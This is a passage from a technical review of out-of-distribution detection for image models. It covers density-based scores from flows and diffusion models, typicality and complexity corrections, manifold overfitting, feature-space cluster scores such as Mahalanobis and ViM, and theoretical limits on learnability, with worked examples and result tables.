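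### Adding local dimension to the score

Kamkari and colleagues' detector accepts an image only if both its density and its local dimension are high enough. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the singular values above a cut-off in the Jacobian of the map from codes to images. Each counted value corresponds to a direction in which a small change in the code noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they adapt Stanczuk and colleagues' method. They set the cut-off so that the estimates for training images match those from local PCA, so this step needs no OOD images.

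The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the familiar images named first. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. The normalized autoencoder is a density model designed for OOD detection. This section explains the complexity correction later.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, Omniglot | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
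| Flow, density | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 39.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Flow, density with complexity correction | 93.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 47.9 | 77.1 | 63.9 |
| Flow, density and dimension | 95.1 | 86.4 | 93.6 | 65.5 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion, density | 24.0 | 95.2 | 6.4 | 36.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion, density and dimension | 91.2 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 64.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 99.5 | 97.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 96.5 |

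The rise from about 6% to 94% on house numbers is good evidence that their local dimension is lower under these models. With diffusion models, the method performed about as well as Graham and colleagues' reconstruction score, beating it on five of eight pairs of data sets.

However, the AUROC for a detector with two thresholds is generous, because Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires OOD images. Adding the dimension threshold can never reduce the AUROC, since it can be set so low that it has no effect. That is why the figures in the last two columns don't change. A designer has to fix both thresholds in advance, for instance by rejecting the 2.5% of familiar images with the lowest density and the 2.5% with the lowest dimension.

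Faces are still hard to recognize as unfamiliar when the familiar data are CIFAR-10. At k = 20, Pope and colleagues estimate the same intrinsic dimension for both data sets, so there may be little difference to detect. The method may also reject familiar photographs with blank backgrounds, because they combine high density with low dimension.

### What flows learn from images

The geometric argument shows that a model can have a sharp peak of density at unseen house numbers, but not why it would. Kamkari and colleagues refer to earlier work for an explanation, including *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020).

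Flows such as Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one part (a) unchanged and transforms the other (b) as follows:

$$b' = (b+t(a))\,e^{s(a)}$$

A neural network computes t and s from a. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log density, so training favours large values. But a large s also scales up b′, which lowers the density of the code unless b + t(a) is close to zero, so the network has to predict b from a. If its typical error on a pixel is e, the best choice is s = −log e, and cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats for that pixel. A pixel that can be predicted well from its neighbours therefore corresponds to a thin direction of the Gaussian.

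In many of these layers, a and b alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours. Predicting that a pixel resembles its neighbours works on any image with smooth areas. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits accurately. When they made the layers predict the bottom half of an image from the top half and then the reverse, the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used that information to predict the top half.

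They also prove that the training objective does nothing to prevent this. Given any model and any finite set of OOD images, another model exists with the same density on every training image and an arbitrarily high density on the OOD images. The design of the network determines which of the two is learned. Flows can separate the data sets, and did so when Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to lower the density of a particular OOD set. Narrowing the prediction networks also helped. With Fashion-MNIST as the training data, it gave digits a lower density than clothing, but with CelebA, house numbers still had a slightly higher density than faces.

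Nalisnick and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation. If two data sets have the same mean image x₀, a second-order approximation to the difference in their average log density is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\right]$$

where Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the OOD and familiar images. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they show that the data set with less variance gets the higher density, whatever weights the network has learned. SVHN has a similar mean to CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. The explanation also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-gray should raise the density, and it did. However, the derivation covers only this restricted kind of flow, and the approximation is crude so far from the mean.

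### Typicality tests

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. Nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions lie between 26 and 30 from the centre, close to √784 = 28. The density at the centre is e³⁹² times higher than at distance 28, but the region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. The typical set is the region where the log density is close to its average, and it contains nearly all the probability.

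Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore reject images whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. For a batch of M images, the score is

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|$$

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. They set the threshold by resampling held-out familiar images.

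With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Batches make the task much easier because averaging shrinks the random variation between images while the difference between data sets stays the same. A deployed system usually has to judge images one at a time, or in batches that mix familiar and unfamiliar ones. The theory also fits single photographs poorly, since Guth and colleagues found that the log densities of photographs do not concentrate around one value.

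The test cannot detect unfamiliar images whose average density matches that of the familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the densities it assigned to faces and to CIFAR images overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have separated them.

### Corrections for complexity

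Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared the density that models assigned to images with the images' file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation across 12 data sets was below −0.9, so ranking the images by file size alone would have given almost the same order as the model. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, the density rose steadily as the images became simpler.

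Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

A higher S means a more unusual image. The compressor is the second model needed for the entropy argument, a general one that fits all images moderately well. Suppose it uses 5.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and 3.5 for a house number, while a model trained on photographs uses 3.5 and 2.4. Then S is −2.0 for the photograph and −1.1 for the house number, which correctly ranks the house number as more unusual.

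With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0% and on CelebA from 62.1% to 86.3%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, but this figure is inflated because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the familiar set. Unseen CIFAR-10 images, which should score 50%, scored 61.8% against the same set. With PixelCNN++, which treated unseen CIFAR-10 images almost the same as training images, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%.

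The correction also worsens detection in cases where plain density works well. With SVHN as the familiar data, Kamkari and colleagues found that it lowered a flow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 77.1%. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that diffusion models depend on complexity in the same way, especially at low noise levels, and proposes a similar correction for them. When Kamkari and colleagues adapted this correction to their own diffusion model, it reached an AUROC of 82.9% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 32.6% with the two data sets reversed.

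### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

A more basic objection is that density depends on how the image is encoded. If f is an invertible re-encoding, the density of f(x) is the density of x divided by |det ∂f/∂x|. For example, a model might give the same density to two 784-pixel images, one with every pixel at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Storing each pixel as its square loses no information, but the derivative of the square is 0.2 at the dark pixels and 1.8 at the bright ones, so the dark image's density becomes 9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁷⁴⁸, times that of the bright one.

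Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether an image is an outlier should not depend on its encoding, at least for a perfect model with unlimited data. They show that re-encoding the images can rank them by density in any order. Another re-encoding spreads the data evenly over a cube, where every image has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject any of them.

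The proof assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. Kamkari and colleagues think that the supports of data sets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap. In that case, the true CIFAR-10 density of an SVHN house number is zero in every encoding, and a perfect model would reject it. But the argument still applies to trained flows, which give every image a positive density. The argument is weaker against intrinsic dimension, because a smooth invertible re-encoding does not change the dimension of a surface. The re-encoding can still move singular values across a detector's cut-off, however.

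### Manifold overfitting

If images lie exactly on a thin surface, no density over the full image space can correctly describe their distribution. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model trained to fit such a density can learn the surface without learning how the images are distributed on it.

In their simplest example, each data point is a single number, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model consists of two Gaussians of standard deviation σ at those points, with weights λ and 1 − λ. For small σ, the average log likelihood is, up to a constant,

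$$0.3\log\lambda+0.7\log(1-\lambda)-\log\sigma$$

The first two terms come to −0.61 with the correct weight, λ = 0.3, and to −1.19 with λ = 0.8. Halving σ adds 0.69, more than the 0.58 lost by using the wrong weight. As σ shrinks to zero, the likelihood grows without limit for any λ between 0 and 1, so a high likelihood is no evidence that the weights are right. A variational autoencoder trained on these data gave the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7.

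Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it matches the distribution of the data, there are full-dimensional densities that come ever closer to it while growing without limit on the surface and falling to zero away from it. A detector that relies on such a density may therefore misjudge which images on the surface are common and which are rare.

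This does not explain the likelihood paradox. In the limit, the density is zero off the surface, so an unfamiliar image there would get the lowest possible score. Real flows are also far from the limit. Designers usually add random noise of up to one brightness step to each pixel before training, which keeps the average negative log-likelihood from falling below zero bits per dimension. Glow's average on CIFAR-10 is about 3.5. But the noise does not rule out this kind of overfitting, since Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found it even when the data were only close to a surface.

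Their remedy is to compress the images to d numbers and then fit the density to these codes. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the true distribution. But a density on the surface doesn't measure how far an image is from the surface. Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, therefore add a term for this distance. They train a flow so that the first d numbers of its code are enough to rebuild a familiar image. Their score is the negative log density on the learned surface plus a multiple of the reconstruction error, and they set the multiple from the spread of the errors.

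The density term can detect images that reconstruction error alone misses because they lie on the surface but outside the support. Razavi and colleagues also include Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction and report that learning the manifold helps in some scenarios. The method still needs a single d for the whole data set, although dimension can vary widely between photographs.

### Density scores in 2025 and 2026

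Better models have not removed the preference for simple images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that many independently trained networks rank images with smooth backgrounds and little detail highest. It also reports that the preference persists in models trained only on the tenth of the images with the lowest density, or on a single such image. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that much of the preference comes from the networks and not from the training data.

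Recent detectors therefore use a generative model but score images by something other than its density. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests whether the code that a flow assigns to a single image looks like a random draw from a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian density of a code depends only on the code's length, so it misses any pattern among the values. Kirichenko and colleagues had noticed such patterns, with the edges of an unfamiliar image still visible in its code. Length alone is also a weak signal. In Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality experiments, a test of code length flagged only 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images in each. Bomatter and colleagues report that their test has no bias towards simple images, and a designer can set its false-alarm rate without any OOD data.

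Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue against relying on any single score. They prove that if many images share a score, some can become more common and others rarer without changing the distribution of scores, so no test based on that score can detect the change. The proof uses only distributions of images that could already occur in the training data, which makes the result less damaging than it sounds. Their practical argument is stronger, because scores from several detectors separated CIFAR-10 from unfamiliar images well but overlapped heavily between different kinds of unfamiliar image. Their own method records several measures of similarity as a diffusion model restores an image, and uses them to detect a change and identify its kind.

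Other methods use the density of a trained network's features instead of the density of pixels. Järve and colleagues fit a diffusion model to the features of a trained ResNet-18. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses a trained network's features, but scores them by a ratio of the slope of the log density to its curvature. This ratio is fairly constant for familiar images and shifts for unfamiliar ones.

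Kirichenko and colleagues had tried an early version of this, fitting a flow to the 1,792 features of a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. With CelebA or SVHN as the familiar data, the AUROC was close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the flow now ranked them in the right order, but the AUROC was only 73%.

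## Relying on class clusters in a classifier's features

A flow probably does better on a classifier's features than on pixels because training arranges the features by class. The gaps between classes in pixel space may be too narrow to use, but a classifier that learns its task well creates gaps between the classes in its feature space.

### How training forms the clusters

Let h be the feature vector of an image. The output layer gives class k the score w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is a vector of learned weights and b_k a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_k. For a training image of class y the loss is −log p_y, which falls fastest when h moves in the direction

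$$w_y-\sum_k p_k w_k$$

Suppose a network has two classes, cats and trucks, and gives a cat photograph a 70% probability of being a cat. Training then pushes the photograph's features in the direction 0.3(w_cat − w_truck), where w_cat and w_truck are the weight vectors for the two classes. It pushes the features of every cat photograph this way and those of every truck photograph the opposite way, less strongly as the network grows more confident in the correct class. This opens a gap between the classes in feature space, even if there was none in pixel space. Training therefore makes the multi-class hypothesis partly true for the known classes.

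The loss depends only on differences between class scores, so with C classes, at most C − 1 directions in feature space affect it. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, measured how much of the feature space a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 used. The outermost layer they examined has 512 features, but the training images' features spanned only 85 dimensions, and 29 of those held 99.5% of the variance.

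### Four scores and a worked example

The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the features:

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features around their own class means. A small deviation counts heavily in a direction where familiar images vary little. The usual argument for a single Σ is that if all classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the ideal classifier is a softmax over linear scores, which is what the output layer computes. But the converse doesn't hold, and a network can classify well with clusters of different shapes. When Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network with three features on four of the MNIST digits, one class spread mainly along a single axis and the others did not.

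A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the k-th nearest training vector, often after scaling all vectors to length one. It requires no assumption about the clusters' shape.

The residual score is the length of the part of h that lies outside the main subspace, the directions in which the training features vary most. ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds a multiple of this residual r(x) to the energy E(x) that VOS uses, which is low when any class has a high score:

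$$\mathrm{ViM}(x)=\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert+E(x)$$

The factor α is the average highest class score on familiar images divided by their average residual. Multiplying the residual by α puts it on the same scale as the class scores, so that it acts as the score of an extra, unfamiliar class.

A prototype score is the highest cosine similarity between h and any class prototype, so it compares only directions. The prototype can be the class mean or the weights w_k.

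Suppose a network with three features has four training photographs of cats, at (4, 2, 0.1), (4, −2, −0.1), (2, 2, −0.1) and (2, −2, 0.1). Four training photographs of trucks have the same features, except that the first feature is 6 lower. The class means are (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), the variances within each class are 1, 4 and 0.01, and the first two features form the main subspace. The table gives the scores of four new images, with the square root of M in the third column.

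| New image | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second neighbour | Residual | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat | (3.5, 2, 0.1) | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Striped fabric | (3.5, 2, 0.5) | 5.12 | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Boat | (0, 2, 0) | 3.16 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (3, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.42 | 0 | 0.95 |

The fabric differs from the cat only in the third feature. The Mahalanobis distance and the residual detect this difference, while the other two scores barely change. With ViM, if the highest class score averages 10, α is 100 and the fabric's residual is scaled to 50, far above any class score. The boat lies between the two classes but inside the main subspace, so its residual is zero. The dog looks more familiar than the new cat on every score.

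Ndiour and colleagues used a residual alongside a likelihood, for the same reason as Razavi and colleagues. On its own, the residual performed inconsistently. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 96.7% in the outermost layer but 48.5% in the next layer they examined. The residual is also unlikely to detect near-OOD images, since Abrahao found that the features of these images lay almost entirely within the training subspace.

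### Neural collapse

If training continues after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, each class's features often converge on the class mean. In full neural collapse, the means also become equally long, and the angle between any two has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. That angle is 120° for three classes and just over 90° for 200. The output weights line up with the means, so the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

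Collapse can make detection easy. The features of familiar images have a cosine close to 1 with their own class mean, whereas a vector halfway between two perpendicular means has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. But collapse also removes the variation within a class, including information that might have distinguished an unfamiliar dog from the cats in the training set. Collapse is a property of the training images' features, and it does not guarantee that unfamiliar images will fall between the classes.

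Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned after pretraining on ImageNet. They sorted the OOD data sets into near, mid and far by distance from the familiar images in the feature space of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. They then tested which scores were statistically tied for best.

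On the convolutional network, the leading methods for near-OOD images were the energy, the highest raw class score and NNGuide, which multiplies the energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest training vectors. For mid- and far-OOD images, they were NNGuide, the cosine with the nearest output weights, and fDBD, which measures the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. On the transformer, two quite different methods led at all three distances. One was GradNorm, which measures how strongly the output weights would change if one trained the network to give every class the same probability. The other was the reconstruction error of kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA.

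Their measurements of collapse suggest why. Spread compares variation within classes with variation between them. Misalignment compares the class means with the output weights, and is 0 if they match and 2 if they are unrelated.

| Training data | Spread, VGG-13 | Spread, ViT | Misalignment, VGG-13 | Misalignment, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 | 0.0120 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0.0095 | 0.0152 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
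| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 | 0.0124 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 0.0021 | 0.0372 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The cosine score did best on the convolutional network trained on TinyImageNet, which has by far the tightest clusters. Prototypes poorly describe the transformer, whose means and weights point in quite different directions.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the cosine score's weaker performance on CIFAR-100 partly to a lack of collapse within classes, but the spread within classes is slightly lower there than on CIFAR-10. The higher misalignment is a more likely explanation. The comparison also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because only the transformer was pretrained. TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets for the CIFAR models, consists of ImageNet classes, so the transformer had probably already seen similar images. The OOD comparisons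 also exclude misclassified familiar images, which a deployed system can't do.

### Training for tighter clusters

Some detectors train the clusters deliberately. Li, Chang and Chen (2024), in *Learning Multi-Manifold Embedding for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, build on a method called CIDER, which scales every feature vector z to length one and gives each class a prototype μ_k. For an image of class y, one part of the loss is

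$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mu_y\cdot z/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mu_j\cdot z/\tau)}$$

which pulls the image towards its own prototype, and a second part pushes the prototypes apart. With τ = 0.1 small differences matter. If there are two classes and the cosines are 0.9 and 0.6, the first class gets a probability of 95%.

A single prototype suits a class that forms a single cluster. PALM, a later method, gives every class several prototypes. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that fixing the number per class causes prototypes of different classes to collide. In a PALM model trained on CIFAR-100 with six prototypes per class, 55 of the 600 prototypes were within a cosine distance of 0.01 of another class's prototype. Most collisions were between similar classes, such as leopards and tigers or roses and tulips.

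APEX chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It fits mixtures of different numbers of Gaussians to the class's image features from DINOv2, a large encoder trained without labels, and keeps the number that best balances fit and simplicity. After training, it scores images with a Mahalanobis distance that shrinks for classes whose prototypes are compact and well separated. No collisions remained between prototypes of different classes, although the smallest distance between them was 0.013, only just above the collision threshold.

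The table gives Peng and colleagues' averages in per cent, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. SSD+ uses the Mahalanobis distance and kNN+ uses the nearest-neighbour distance, both on features trained to bring images of the same class together.

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83.6 | 74.6 | 87.2 | 72.3 |
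| SSD+ | 67.2 | 85.9 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| kNN+ | 60.2 | 86.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| CIDER | 47.0 | 87.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| PALM | 33.4 | 92.5 | 66.5 | 79.8 |
| APEX | 29.3 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 81.0 |

APEX has a modest advantage over PALM. On far-OOD images its AUROC was 0.44 points higher, less than the standard deviation of 0.52 that Peng and colleagues report for APEX. They also gave the chosen numbers of prototypes to the wrong classes. Without the adjusted score, the FPR95 was 30.8% with the shuffled numbers and 30.1% with the correct ones, compared with 33.4% for PALM. Most of the improvement remained after the shuffling, although they conclude that matching the number to the class is essential.

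Better clusters helped much more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. From kNN+ to APEX, AUROC rose by almost seven points on far-OOD images and by two on near-OOD images. Tightening a cluster does not help detect unfamiliar images that land inside it.

### Unfamiliar images inside a known cluster

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem has no simple fix. A feature score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and a confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the image comes from another distribution.

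Their clearest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 classes airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, however, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

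A network trained on three classes is an extreme case, since a network with more classes has to learn more distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network and each OOD data set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate the features of familiar images from those of OOD images, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. Even with this training on OOD images, which a real detector doesn't get, the oracle made substantial errors on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the 1,000.

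Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from 100% irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method can avoid it. That is strictly too strong, because when known classes surround a group of images, as with the boats midway between cats and trucks in the example above, a Mahalanobis distance can separate the group but a linear classifier can't. In their comparisons across networks of different sizes, though, the best of six existing scores always did worse than the oracle.

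The limit also applies only to the layer they used. Earlier layers can keep information that the last one discards. When Ndiour and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 73.6% in the outermost layer and 91.5% in the earliest one they examined. Their CIFAR-10 network showed no such trend, so a designer can't assume an earlier layer will be better.

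### Useful directions among irrelevant ones

Even when the features contain the relevant difference, variation in other directions can hide it in a distance score. Suppose the Mahalanobis score adds up 512 independent directions, each contributing 1 on average for familiar images. The total then averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If unfamiliar images are shifted by three standard deviations in one direction and are ordinary in the rest, their totals are only 9 higher on average, and the AUROC is about 58%. With 32 directions, including the useful one, it would be about 76%.

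Li and colleagues measured this effect on the four ImageNet networks. They applied PCA to the familiar and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. On the transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

A designer can't make this choice without OOD images, and a choice made for one kind of OOD image does not carry over to another. With one of the transformers, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it considerably worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. ViM and a modified Mahalanobis distance are meant to identify the useful directions from familiar images alone, but on the transformers they performed little or no better than the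 ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Fitting the clusters more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues modeled a ResNet-50's ImageNet features as Gaussian clusters, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that has the same variance in every direction. As they did so, the clusters fit the familiar images worse, but detection on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The best distance depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones, as it did for the fabric and the boat.

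### Confidence scores and other remedies

Using the classifier's confidence instead has the same problem, because confidence is a function of the same features. If dogs and cats have the same features, they get the same class probabilities. Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

Classifiers are also less confident on familiar images that show several classes, which are common in ImageNet. When Li and colleagues used only such images as the familiar set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD data sets, the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

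They examined several remedies:

- Adding a feature score to a confidence score helped some networks on textures, but gave no consistent advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.
- Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure on real outliers improved detection of most new classes. It also reduced accuracy by over ten points on changed versions of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy pictures, which many designers would want the network to handle.
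- Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain the network's weights are. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar, and in a test with three classes detection got worse with more data.
- An extra class for outliers worked only when the training outliers resembled the later ones. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers, the network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

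I find the argument about discarded features convincing, but the title claims more. Every detector designed without OOD images has to assume something about how they will differ from the training images, whether or not it uses a classifier. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an image comes from a different distribution, which requires the same kind of assumption.

### Whether broad pretraining supplies the missing features

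A natural response is to use features from an encoder trained on far more than the known classes. That training encourages the encoder to distinguish cats from dogs, even if the classifier built on it only has to separate cats from trucks.

Li and colleagues' own results partly support this. With ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data, the highest class probability had an FPR95 of 77.4% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% on the largest version of DINOv2. Using the highest raw score instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 44.8%. The oracle's error also fell slowly as the encoders grew, but was still over 5% for the largest. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so newer encoders may well do better.

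Choosing which feature directions to use is the harder problem to fix. Even on the largest encoder, the best existing score was well behind the oracle, and choosing the right components for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of the gap. Pretraining can supply the missing feature, but a broad encoder also learns many others, most of them irrelevant to any particular unfamiliar image, and the designer still doesn't know which one to use.

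Some of the best results also come from encoders that had already seen the test classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC but almost the same accuracy on the known classes. The higher AUROC is useful if the deployed system will encounter the same kinds of object, but it is not evidence that the detector would notice something absent from the pretraining data, such as a new kind of industrial defect.

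Fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that when an encoder that distinguishes dogs, foxes and wolves is fine-tuned on a task with only a dog class, the new boundary may enclose all three. If so, a designer could classify with the fine-tuned network but compute the OOD score with an unaltered copy of the encoder. Peng and colleagues used DINOv2 features only to count clusters and did not test how well those features detect unfamiliar images by themselves.

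A few examples of the OOD images a detector is expected to encounter may improve detection more than a larger encoder would, because they show which feature directions matter. Li, Chang and Chen report that their detector, given ten OOD images at test time and no retraining, matched a method trained on 80 million outliers. The benefit probably extends only to images that resemble the examples.

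## Checking a detector where the assumptions fail

Both hypotheses describe the distribution of the training images, and neither implies anything about where OOD images lie. Examples of OOD images help a detector because they provide some of that information. A detector trained on the digits 0 to 5 may learn a surface that includes every neat pen stroke, in which case a 7 lies on it too. Conversely, if the training images show a mug on a turntable under one lamp, a photograph taken with a second lamp on lies off their surface, although it shows the same mug.

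The 7 is a semantic shift, in which a new class appears, and the second lamp is a covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses these terms.

A designer could extend the multi-class hypothesis by also assuming that each class absent from training has its own surface. This assumption concerns images nobody has collected, and it does not specify how wide the gap between surfaces is.

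### When a detector can learn from familiar images alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what has to be true of the familiar and OOD images together. They give each decision rule h an error on familiar images, R_in, and an error on OOD images, R_out, and combine the two:

$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\mathrm{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R_{\mathrm{out}}(h)$$

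Here α is the share of images that are OOD. The algorithm is trained only on familiar images. Detection is learnable if, for every α and every pair of distributions under consideration, the error of the rule the algorithm produces approaches the lowest error of any available rule as the training set grows.

For a fixed rule, R_α is a straight line in α. The training images contain no information about α, so one rule has to serve for all values, and the lowest reachable error must therefore be a straight line too:

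$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\mathrm{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\mathrm{out}}(h)$$

Overlap between familiar and OOD images breaks this condition. Suppose familiar images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD images evenly between 0.8 and 1.8, so that a fifth of each falls in the overlap. A rule that accepts the overlap has an error of 0.2α, and a rule that rejects it has an error of 0.2(1 − α). With equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, neither rule has an error below 0.1. But the right-hand side of the condition is zero, because accepting everything produces no errors on familiar images and rejecting everything produces none on OOD images.

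So no rule is perfect, and the better choice depends on α. If 10% of the images are OOD, accepting the overlap gives an error of 2% and rejecting it gives an error of 18%. If 90% are OOD, the two errors swap. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes learning impossible whenever the available rules include one with no error on familiar images and one with no error on OOD images. They conjecture that learning may still be possible in some cases where the known classes themselves overlap.

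Disjoint supports are not enough to make OOD detection learnable either. A finite training set leaves the edge of the support uncertain, and OOD images may lie anywhere beyond it. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for all pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions with disjoint supports only if the number of possible images is finite. Strictly speaking, the number is finite, since 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. But with a single known class, learnability also requires that the network can represent almost every way of dividing those images into accepted and rejected, which no real network can do.

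Their positive result requires the supports of the familiar and OOD distributions to be more than some fixed distance τ apart. A nearest-neighbour detector then works with enough data, because almost every familiar image will be within τ of a training image and no OOD image will be. The manifold hypothesis helps because the number of training images needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension d, not the ambient dimension D. The multi-class hypothesis does not imply the required gap, since it concerns only gaps between known classes.

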